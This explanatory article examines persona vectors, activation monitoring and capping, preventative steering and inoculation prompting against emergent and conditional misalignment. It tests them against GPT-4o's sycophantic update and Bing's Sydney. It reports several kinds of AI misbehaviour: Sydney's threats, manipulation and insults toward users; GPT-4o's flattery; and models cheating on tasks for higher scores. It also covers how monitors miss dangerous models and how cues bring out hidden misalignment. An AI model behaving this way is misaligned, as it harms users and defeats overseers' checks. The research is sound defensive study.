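His probes classified users' requests rather than the character the model had taken on, so their error rates do not apply directly to persona vectors. A similar confusion is likely, though. If a novelist asks for a murderer's monologue, the "evil" reading will probably rise even though the model is behaving as it should. A developer could include such cases when setting the threshold.

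### Comparing internal readings with behavior

Another approach is to test a model's behavior instead of its activations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks a model the same set of questions before and after a change and compares the share of acceptable answers. He also samples each model twice to measure how much the result varies when nothing has changed. On questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, the smallest shift the method could detect was about 3 percentage points for a model that reasons before answering and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that answer directly. Outsiders can use the method without access to the model's activations, but it requires hundreds of answers and tests a version of a model rather than a conversation in progress.

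Kaplan compared a model's internal readings with its answers by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to the power-seeking questions barely changed as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. The internal reading for power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did when all the advice was harmful. This reading therefore showed a change that the usual test, with reasoning on, would have missed.

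The same reading would also have caused a false alarm. Training on correct advice alone shifted it about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice. Kaplan calls the internal readings "sensitive but not specific" and recommends comparing them with those of a model trained on harmless data. But the correct advice may not have been entirely harmless. With reasoning off, the model trained on it had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's, although Kaplan had not planned that comparison.

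The best measured error rates also come from fine-tuning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, examined 468 versions of four models saved during training. A monitor based on a single "evil" vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A monitor that combined seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%.

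The seven-trait monitor detected dangerous training runs well but usually gave no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that turned dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Each reading was also averaged over 115 prompts, which is far more data than a live conversation provides.

### What an alarm needs to prevent harm

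To get a useful warning, a developer has to choose the right trait to monitor, which is difficult when nobody has foreseen the failure. Monitoring a vector for "evil" may not detect a chatbot becoming possessive or starting to claim a human past. Nghiem and colleagues found that the choice of traits matters a lot. When they replaced their seven traits with seven others, such as formality and humor, the monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous versions. The most useful traits also differed between models. Monitoring the Assistant Axis could detect some unforeseen characters, but it would also raise more alarms about harmless ones.

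The threshold also has to suit the model. Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to a larger Qwen model without adjusting it, and it missed every dangerous version. After they recalibrated it on data from that model, it missed 16.4% of them.

Even a well-calibrated monitor produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and one in a thousand goes badly wrong. The monitor catches 95% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

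| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 950 |
| Good | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms are correct, or about one in 22. For half of them to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one good conversation in a thousand. Adding a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about 900 bad conversations and 400 good ones flagged. In practice, the mistakes would probably not be independent, since a murderer's monologue in a novel could set off both checks.

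The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on how it responds to flagged conversations. Ending them all would wrongly cut off almost 20,000 users a day. Switching on activation capping would do less damage, because the conversation could continue and a good answer might change very little. Human reviewers could also check flagged conversations, but reviewing 20,930 a day would require a large staff, and the reviewers would usually see an answer only after the user had read it.

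Anthropic suggests that users might also benefit from seeing the readings, for instance to learn that a model may be flattering them. Karny and colleagues tried something similar by showing half of their participants a chart of the predicted traits of the chatbot they were designing. Those who saw the chart did not revise their prompts more often than the others, but they trusted the chatbot more. Most of them were probably designing harmless chatbots, so the extra trust may have been deserved, but the study does not show that such a chart would warn users about a harmful one.

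A shift is much easier to detect when a single cause, such as a bad system prompt, affects every conversation at once. An operator can then watch the average reading instead of judging each conversation separately. Averaging 10,000 independent readings makes the random scatter 100 times smaller, so even a slight shift would stand out within minutes on a busy service. The remedy is also simple if someone is watching and has the authority to restore the old prompt.

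## Does preventative steering keep bad traits out during fine-tuning?

Monitoring and capping don't change a model's weights. Preventative steering is used during fine-tuning, when a developer changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The aim is for the model to learn what is useful in those examples without picking up a bad trait from them.

### How a narrow dataset changes a whole persona

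Emergent misalignment is the best-known way for fine-tuning to go wrong. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Such a model may praise Nazis, lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) lists causes from earlier work that are less obvious than insecure code, including sequences of "evil" numbers and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters.

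A model could learn to write bad code and still behave well otherwise. But Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment confined to one subject, and is also more stable. Training tends to find the easier solution. This is a particular problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because they may not be able to tell from a customer's data that it will make the model generally misaligned.

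### Supplying the trait so that the weights don't have to

To use preventative steering, a developer first makes a persona vector for the unwanted trait. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, usually at one layer and for every token, then removes the vector before anyone uses the model. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The model doesn't need to become more evil to fit evil examples, because the vector has already moved it in that direction.

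In a toy example, suppose that fitting the training examples requires a shift of 4 along the "evil" vector. If the developer supplies 3, the weights need to learn only 1, and only that 1 remains after the developer removes the vector.

| Shift supplied by the vector | Shift the weights learn, and the deployed model keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 |
| −3 | 7 |

In the third row, the developer steers too strongly toward evil during training, so the weights learn to offset the steering and the deployed model ends up less evil than it started. In the last row, the developer steers away from evil during training, so the weights have to shift further toward evil to fit the training data.

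Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on evil answers and then measured the model's projection on the "evil" vector. Compared with the original model, the projection rose by 5.7 without a defense and fell by 7.0 with preventative steering. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on another 7B model, with a single training run per condition, in which steering away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%.

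The toy example is still too simple. If the vector supplied only what the examples call for, it should help the model predict them. Grant and colleagues found that it helped only at low strengths. At strength 2, their usual setting, the model's prediction error was higher with the vector than without it (3.97 against 3.70). Protection still improved as they increased the strength. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model scored 63.3 for evil at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. The method therefore seems to depend partly on supplying more than the examples call for, as in the third row.

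A model can also develop a bad persona in more than one way. Grant and colleagues directly changed the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the model. When they forced its component along the "evil" vector to point away from evil, one pass through the evil data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. But when they only deleted that component, the score was 89.6. The model evidently became evil by changing in other directions, which a single number doesn't capture.

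### Anthropic's experiment and the screening of training data

Anthropic built datasets that induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the data had no obvious connection with these traits. For example, a model trained on a set of wrong answers to math problems showed all three traits.

The researchers compared two methods. In the first, they let the model acquire the trait during fine-tuning, then subtracted the persona vector whenever the model generated text. This reversed the change in persona but made the model less capable. In the second, called preventative steering, they added the vector during training. This also limited the traits, with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

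Subtraction also has to run for as long as the model is in use, while preventative steering ends with training. A company could apply preventative steering to a model and then release the weights without relying on others to keep a correction switched on.

Persona vectors can also help a developer choose training data. Anthropic took samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, and scored each by its "projection difference", an estimate of how much training on it would strengthen a trait. It then fine-tuned models on high-scoring, low-scoring and random samples. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring samples usually showed less.

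This pattern held even after a language model had removed samples that openly displayed the trait, so the score detected something a reader would miss. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. A developer might want to keep some of this material, since deleting all the roleplay would also remove ordinary fiction. Preventative steering offers a way to train on the data anyway.

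The test compared samples from the two ends of the ranking. It shows that the score is informative, but a developer who removes only the worst few percent of a large dataset should expect a smaller effect. Screening also has the same weakness as monitoring, since someone has to name the trait in advance.

### How well it does in independent tests

Kaczér and colleagues tested five defenses on Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,400 examples from each of four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to eight general questions, each asked in three formats. The researchers also asked questions about the training subject, because they wanted a defense that prevents the general damage but still lets the model learn its task, even a dubious one.

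The table below shows the 7B model's averages over the four datasets. A good defense scores low in the first and last columns and high in the middle column.

| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
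| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |

The KL penalty penalizes the model when its predictions move away from the original model's. To select safe examples, the researchers looked for ordinary chat answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than an aligned model did, and mixed in enough to add 5% to the data. They discuss inoculation prompting as a method closely related to preventative steering that uses words instead of a vector. The fifth defense, which penalizes changes to the model's internal activations, had almost no effect.

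By their calculation, preventative steering removed 96.6% of the emergent misalignment, the best result of the five. Its weakness is in the middle column, where the average hides large differences between subjects. The steered model learned to write insecure code about as often as the undefended one, but its rate of harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. In the 32B model, harmful medical answers fell from 64.3% to 3.2%. Most developers would welcome those drops, but they mean that the vector blocked what the fine-tuning taught as well as its side effects. That would be a problem if the fine-tuning taught something useful that merely resembled the trait.

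Preventative steering interfered less with harmless training. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7B model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, steering did no clear damage, but the KL penalty stopped the model from learning any version in which the meanings had changed. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, steering raised accuracy from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs. The researchers don't know why, but suggest the vector may prevent the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

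Protection was much weaker in other tests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, the models then scored between 89% and 100% for these traits. At the highest steering strength tested, sycophancy was still 27.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, 59.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 76.4% in Qwen 2.5 14B, and hallucination was at least 70% in all three.

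Grant and colleagues also had little success with hallucination. Preventative steering lowered the score from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in a smaller Qwen 3 model.

The results probably differ because the training data did. Kaczér and colleagues used examples of subtly bad advice on one subject. The evil persona was a by-product, and the model could fit the examples without it. Tang and Grant trained on answers that displayed the trait openly, so a model had to express the trait to fit them. Steering strength also matters. Kaczér and colleagues used a strength of 5, while Tang and colleagues went no higher than 3, though the scales may not match exactly between experiments.

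Raising the steering strength can also stop the model from learning harmless habits. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, and treated the capitals as a harmless habit that the model should still learn. Without a defense, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. At strength 2 it wrote 50.8% in capitals, and at strength 3 or above steering blocked the evil trait almost completely but also blocked the capitals. A vector for evil has no obvious connection with capital letters, so preventative steering is less selective than its description suggests.

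Preventative steering can also change behavior other than the target trait. Training on hallucinated answers made Tang and colleagues' models much more willing to comply with harmful requests, and adding the hallucination vector undid most of this damage. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the success rate of one standard set of attacks fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which were not always good. In Llama, the success rate of the same attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a developer who checks only the target trait and a general benchmark would miss both effects.

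Grant and colleagues propose a check that takes little compute and can be done before training. A developer runs some of the training examples through the model with and without the steering vector, to see whether the vector reverses the push toward the trait. The check correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would give some protection against sycophancy, while a "sycophancy" vector would give little against evil. But it isn't a guarantee, because in Qwen 2.5 7B the hallucination vector reversed the push strongly and still barely protected the model.

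Kaczér, Grant and their colleagues trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of all the model's weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that takes much less compute to train. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a comparison in a 32B model in which adapter training on insecure code brought out the misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A large developer that trains all the weights may therefore see a different kind of damage, which a single persona vector may fit less well.

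### Putting the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without access to activations. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. Because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model's default persona to change. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. The second group found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the trait before fine-tuning, the better it protects.

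Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting at strengths that did similar damage to the harmless habit of writing in capitals. The two methods worked about equally well when a normal model was fine-tuned on strongly evil data. The model's evil score was 91.7 without a defense, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting.

When the model was already evil, further training on evil data with the vector in place lowered the score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7. This fits the toy example, in which a vector can overshoot and leave the weights pushing in the opposite direction. The inoculation prompt made the evil answers easier to predict but did not reverse the push toward evil.

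A prompt also works only if the model follows it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep three behaviors that are hard to prompt for out of models, including hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write on request, and a cipher that the model did not yet know. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

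Riché and colleagues propose a third way to supply the trait. They first train a small adapter on only the unwanted behavior, attach it while they train the model on its real task, and then remove it. Over nine experiments with several model families, this suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering, but the model also kept less of what it was supposed to learn. Variants with adjustable adapters balanced the two better. The uncertainty is wide enough that the ranking could change with other tasks.

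Concept ablation takes the opposite approach and deletes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. In the same comparison, it did worse on average than either steering or inoculation prompting.

For large developers, the most important difference may be in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. Kaczér and colleagues used it to train Qwen 2.5 3B on grade-school math. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% both with ordinary training and with an inoculation prompt. With the "evil" vector added, accuracy fell to 38% at strength 5, and the model learned nothing even at strength 1.

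This is probably because supervised fine-tuning uses fixed examples, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which the vector spoils. The test used one small model and a vector for evil, so a milder trait might do less harm. Unlike preventative steering, though, inoculation prompting has some evidence of working in reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, where the original bad behavior was cheating on tasks for a higher score.

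### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues reported that models given any of three common remedies for emergent misalignment often still act misaligned when a cue is present. They call this conditional misalignment. It resembles the effect of the trigger words that Su and colleagues deliberately trained into their models, but it is unintentional.

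One of the remedies was to dilute the bad data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and it gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that told it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

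Another remedy was to train the model on good data after the bad. After training on 10,000 helpful examples, the model showed almost no misalignment on the standard test. With the coding prompt, the misalignment rate was 0.41%, which is low but about ten times the rate without it.

To test inoculation prompting, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model seemed well-behaved without that prompt, but it gave misaligned answers under the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". It did so especially often with a prompt that encouraged political incorrectness in nearly the same words as the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July 2025. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code responded to these prompts this way.

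The team also fine-tuned models on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, using "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation prompt. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models that had no inoculation. Some inoculated models also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

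The inoculation prompt brought out less misalignment when training conditions were closer to real reinforcement learning. With the prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it trained on answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the misalignment even more for DeepSeek-V3.1.

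Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering, which they call beyond the scope of their paper. It might be safer than inoculation prompting, because a user can type something that resembles an inoculation prompt but cannot add a vector to the model's activations. Grant and colleagues also checked whether the model merely learns to be evil when its activations are unusual. If so, a random vector of the same size should also work, but it left 98% of the evil in place, so the content of the vector matters.

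These arguments aren't conclusive. Researchers make a persona vector by prompting a model to show the trait, so a suitable prompt will move the activations in much the same direction as the vector did. Grant and colleagues also found that changing the system prompt from the one used in training removed most of the evil that remained after their defenses. The remaining behavior was therefore partly tied to its training context, which is how conditional misalignment begins. Riché and colleagues extended their search for accidental triggers to preventative steering and other methods. They say only that the conclusions were similar to those of their main comparison, in which inoculation prompting produced the most triggers and simple inoculation adapters the fewest.

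The worry also applies to the other leading defense, which is to mix selected safe examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues recommend this method, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that it is a form of dilution. Until someone runs the matching tests, a developer who uses either method should repeat the safety evaluation with prompts that look like the training data. The developer can do this only for data they already suspect. Screening has an advantage because a model cannot learn a conditional persona from examples that were removed before training.

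### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a May 2 post, the company attributed the behavior to training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

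Preventative steering may not have worked here, even though the failure was a named trait that entered through training and Anthropic had a vector for it a few months later. The evidence for the method comes from supervised fine-tuning, while the update relied on reward signals. Training on a fixed set of sycophantic answers pushes a model toward a certain amount of sycophancy, such as the 4 in the toy example, and a vector can supply most of it. A reward may have no such limit. If users keep giving better ratings to more flattering answers, a model that already flatters because of the vector still gains by flattering more. Supplying 3 would help only if the ratings stopped improving at some point, for instance because users found the praise absurd.

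Even with suitable training data, steering would probably have produced a less sycophantic model rather than a normal one. Users of a product would still notice the 28% to 76% that remained in Tang and colleagues' models. The failed math experiment suggests that steering might also have damaged whatever else OpenAI wanted the update to teach.

Measuring sycophancy would have been more useful than steering against it. OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations and user trials had looked good, that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and that its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Comparing the old and new models' projections on a sycophancy vector might have quantified the testers' impression. A set of questions in which the user is plainly wrong might have done the same without access to activations. Before training the model on the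 new signal, OpenAI could also have screened the answers that users rated highly to see whether the signal rewarded flattery.

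## Would these defenses have stopped Sydney?

Sydney was Microsoft's code name for Bing's chatbot and later became the popular name for the chatbot's alter ego. The alter ego appeared in very long conversations about the chatbot's inner life and in short exchanges in which it became hostile with little provocation. These two kinds of episode probably had different causes, so a defense that would have prevented one might have had no effect on the other.

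### Kevin Roose's conversation

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, chatted with Bing for two hours on the evening of February 14, 2023, and sent 61 messages. He published the complete transcript with his New York Times column *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023).

Roose began by asking about the chatbot's name and rules. Bing refused to show him the rules but wrote that it felt good about them. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked Bing to describe its own and be "as unfiltered as possible". The reply, to his 16th message, included the line "I want to be alive" and a disclaimer that this was "not the real me".

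Roose then asked what destructive acts the shadow self would enjoy. Three times Bing began an alarming answer that vanished, apparently because a safety filter deleted it. When he urged it to continue, it called him "pushy or manipulative" and told him to go away. They made up, and he wrote that he trusted and liked it. Bing offered to tell him a secret, and in reply to his 44th message it wrote that it was really Sydney and was in love with him.

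Roose spent most of the remaining messages trying to change the subject. Bing contradicted him when he said he was happily married. When he asked which programming languages it knew, it listed Python, C++ and Java, then went back to talking about love. It ended thirteen answers in a row by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. Bing wrote a normal answer only when he asked it to "switch back into search mode" and help him buy a rake, and two messages later it was asking for his love again.

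### Short hostile exchanges

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published Bing's confidential rules on Twitter. When the chatbot found out, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The newsletter Stratechery reproduces his tweet quoting these lines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected early examples in *AI #1*, suggests that this exchange started the Sydney episode.

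In another case, a user asked Bing for listings for the latest *Avatar* film, with no questions about its feelings or its shadow self. Bing insisted that it was still 2022 and the film had not come out, then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*.

A similar complaint predates the launch by more than two months. On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. After Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia and threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did confirm that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in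 India in late 2020, using earlier models.

### Microsoft's explanation

In its first-week post, Microsoft blamed Sydney's behavior on sessions of 15 or more questions and the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. It said the tone problem took "a lot of prompting", so most users would not run into it.

Roose's transcript seems to match the figure of 15 questions almost exactly, since the notorious reply was the 16th. But Roose had just asked Sydney for an unfiltered account of its dark side, so the change of subject could explain the reply just as well.

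The evidence for an effect of length is better later in the conversation. A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, so each answer that ended with the same three questions made it more likely that the next one would too. Microsoft listed repetitive answers as a symptom of long sessions. Technical questions kept the models that Lu and colleagues tested close to the Assistant, but Bing's 58th answer, to a question about programming languages, was nominally about Python and still full of love. The earlier messages must therefore have had a strong influence. The laboratory conversations ended after 15 turns and might have missed such an effect.

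The explanation about tone works less well. Roose was polite when Bing accused him of manipulation, and its declarations of love grew more insistent as his replies grew cooler. It often copied his wording while rejecting his meaning. When he promised that he was not in love, it answered, "I promise you, you are in love with me!" Reflecting his tone could explain the friendlier passages, in which he called himself its friend. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had confessed its love.

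Neither explanation accounts well for the argument over *Avatar* or the threat to von Hagen. Those users may have sounded annoyed, but most chatbots can respond to an objection without insulting the person who makes it.

### Was Sydney close to the model's default?

Alternatively, Microsoft and OpenAI may not have trained the model thoroughly enough to give it a stable, polite persona. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that the fine-tuning seemed surprisingly bad, because many of the failures looked new or worse than ChatGPT's. He worried that such behavior might be harder to remove from larger models.

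In a comment on the post, the writer known as Gwern proposed a more specific cause. He guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 "developed in a hurry", trained on sample dialogues but without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that had helped make ChatGPT well-behaved. He later marked the guess as confirmed.

The part about GPT-4 is certainly right. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, last updated that April, lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the chatbot. The evidence about training is weaker. Microsoft says it tested GPT-4 extensively with OpenAI from late summer 2022 and that the findings contributed to "advances in model development", which could mean a great deal of further training or very little. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have tried to reuse existing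 RLHF on the new model and found that it didn't work. In that case the persona would also have been poorly trained, but because the reused RLHF failed rather than because anyone skipped a step.

Gupta's report, if genuine, supports the idea of a poor default, because it shows an earlier version of the product treating a user with much the same contempt. The style of Roose's transcript also supports it. Before anyone mentioned a shadow self, Bing put emoji in nearly every answer and wrote that inappropriate requests made it feel "sad and angry". A model with ChatGPT's training would more likely have said that it had no feelings.

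Most users got a useful search assistant. Microsoft said that 71% of testers gave Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up in the first week, although that figure is weak evidence about long chats. Roose had preferred Bing to Google. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, tried to reproduce the strange conversations, but using the same prompts never seemed to work, and he had to learn how to get the Sydney persona to appear.

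These observations are compatible if Bing had a reasonably good persona for search and a poorly trained one for everything else. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". A company that expects questions about vacations and lawn mowers will probably collect training dialogues about those subjects. When a user asks about the chatbot's own feelings, the model then falls back on characters from pre-training. Thompson quotes a commentator known as janus, who described such characters as "basins" that a model can settle into and thought Sydney was one. On this account, the conversation moved Bing away from its search persona, but incomplete post-training made the move easy and left Sydney as a nearby alternative.

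### Search results about Bing itself

Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing could read about itself on the web. Microsoft says that for each message, the model received the user's text, the recent conversation, Microsoft's system prompt and the top search results. Kniskern's *Microsoft opens up about Prometheus, the model powering Bing Chat* summarizes an engineering account by Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's search and AI work. In his account, a component called the Bing Orchestrator generated a series of internal searches and fed the results to the model to keep its answers current and accurate.

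A search for von Hagen could therefore add to the model's context the news that he had published Bing's rules. Gwern also thought that search results, along with the hurried training, contributed to Sydney's behavior.

Thompson's conversation provides a rough test of this idea. He asked Bing what it knew about von Hagen, and the answer mentioned the tweet about its rules. When he asked whether this bothered it, Bing said no and that von Hagen seemed "friendly and intelligent", although similar information had led to a threat in another conversation. It stayed calm for five messages. It wrote several paragraphs about revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend to be Sydney, with no rules, and a filter then deleted them.

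The comparison suggests that search results prompted Bing's hostility but weren't the source of its hostile character. Gupta's complaint also predates the publication of the rules. The comparison is inexact, though, because von Hagen was chatting under his own name, Thompson was asking about someone else, and Microsoft was updating the system daily.

Most searches seem to have had the opposite effect. Thompson complained that Sydney tended to turn back into Bing whenever he triggered one, and the same thing happened when Roose asked for a rake. Ordinary search results are full of the dry, practical text associated with the Assistant.

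### Capping if the conversation was to blame

Roose's questions resemble the ones that moved models furthest from the Assistant in experiments. He pressed Bing to reflect on its rules, asked what its shadow self was "like in there" and repeatedly encouraged it to be vulnerable. If these questions moved Bing away from a decent default persona, activation capping is well suited to preventing that, because it corrects activations that fall too far from the Assistant regardless of what the user writes.

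One of the replayed conversations described earlier is especially close to Roose's. Lu and colleagues report that as a simulated user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, the uncapped model wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Sydney told Roose that he was the first person who had ever listened to it. With capping, Llama remained friendly and encouraged the user to seek other company.

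Capping might also have prevented the repetition. It works on every token, so it would have changed the first declaration of love before the model could repeat it in later answers. A correction introduced only at the 58th message would have had to overcome the influence of Sydney's many earlier answers, still in the model's context.

Activation capping would probably not have made Bing refuse to discuss a shadow self. In the experiments, capped models still accepted assigned roles but played them more mildly. Bing might have written a few sober paragraphs about Jung and repeated, as a hypothetical, its earlier wish to see the northern lights.

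The defenses look less likely to work in exchanges like von Hagen's. The Assistant Axis separates evaluators and consultants from bards and ghosts, and a warning about "integrity and confidentiality" sounds more like an evaluator than a ghost. A model could threaten someone in that style while staying near the Assistant end of the axis, where capping would not change its activations. Nobody has measured where such a reply falls on the axis, but the positions of the angel and demon personas already show that the axis is a poor measure of malice.

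### Capping if Sydney was the default

All this assumes that the default persona was worth protecting. Developers use the model's default answers to define the Assistant Axis and to choose the minimum projection, so if those answers sound like Sydney, the axis points toward Sydney.

As a toy example, suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how businesslike an answer is and one for how intimate it is, and the role-played characters average (2, 2).

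- A businesslike default averages (8, 2). The difference from the characters is (6, 0), so the axis is v = (1, 0), and the default's projection is 8.
- A Sydney-like default averages (5, 6). The difference is (3, 4), so the axis is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the default's projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8.

If the developer sets the minimum at the default's own projection, the cap treats the same two answers in opposite ways:

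| Answer | Businesslike default, minimum 8 | Sydney-like default, minimum 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about rakes, (8, 2) | 8, unchanged | 6.4, corrected |
| Declaration of love, (4, 8) | 4, corrected | 8.8, unchanged |

Capping keeps responses near the model's default persona just as strongly when that default is bad. With the Sydney-like default, the cap doesn't change the declaration of love, and it makes the advice about rakes more intimate, moving it to about (8.8, 3.1).

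The choice of questions would matter a great deal for a model like Bing. The questions Lu and colleagues used to sample the default Assistant are closer to Roose's than to a search for garden tools, so they would probably have brought out more of Sydney than Bing's ordinary traffic did. Microsoft could have sampled answers to search requests instead, or thrown out default answers it didn't like. The axis would then have pointed toward a character the company chose, even if the model did not play it reliably. The published experiments did not test an axis made this way.

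A possible objection is that the axis does not depend entirely on post-training. In the base versions of Gemma and Llama, its Assistant end was already associated with helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. Lu and colleagues also had these models complete openings about character, such as "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. When steered toward the Assistant, both models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma also less often produced descriptions such as "anxious", "impatient", "stubborn", "energetic" and "enthusiastic", which are roughly the traits someone would want to remove from Sydney.

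If an incompletely trained model still contains this direction, capping could perhaps pull it toward a good character that post-training had failed to establish. The experiment gives only limited support for this. The researchers took the axis from finished chat models, which already had a well-behaved Assistant to measure, and did not show that an axis taken from a badly trained chat model would point the same way. The traits were also less consistent than the professions, since Llama became less curious and creative rather than less anxious or stubborn. Sydney was also extremely friendly to Roose for much of the evening, so "friendly" is not quite its opposite.

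The experiment does suggest a way around the problem, because a direction measured in one version of a model kept much of its meaning in another version of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after Sydney appeared. If a well-behaved version existed in February, the companies could have measured the axis in that version and tried it in Bing. They would still have needed to choose a new minimum and check that the capped model worked, because Bing's version might have used the direction somewhat differently.

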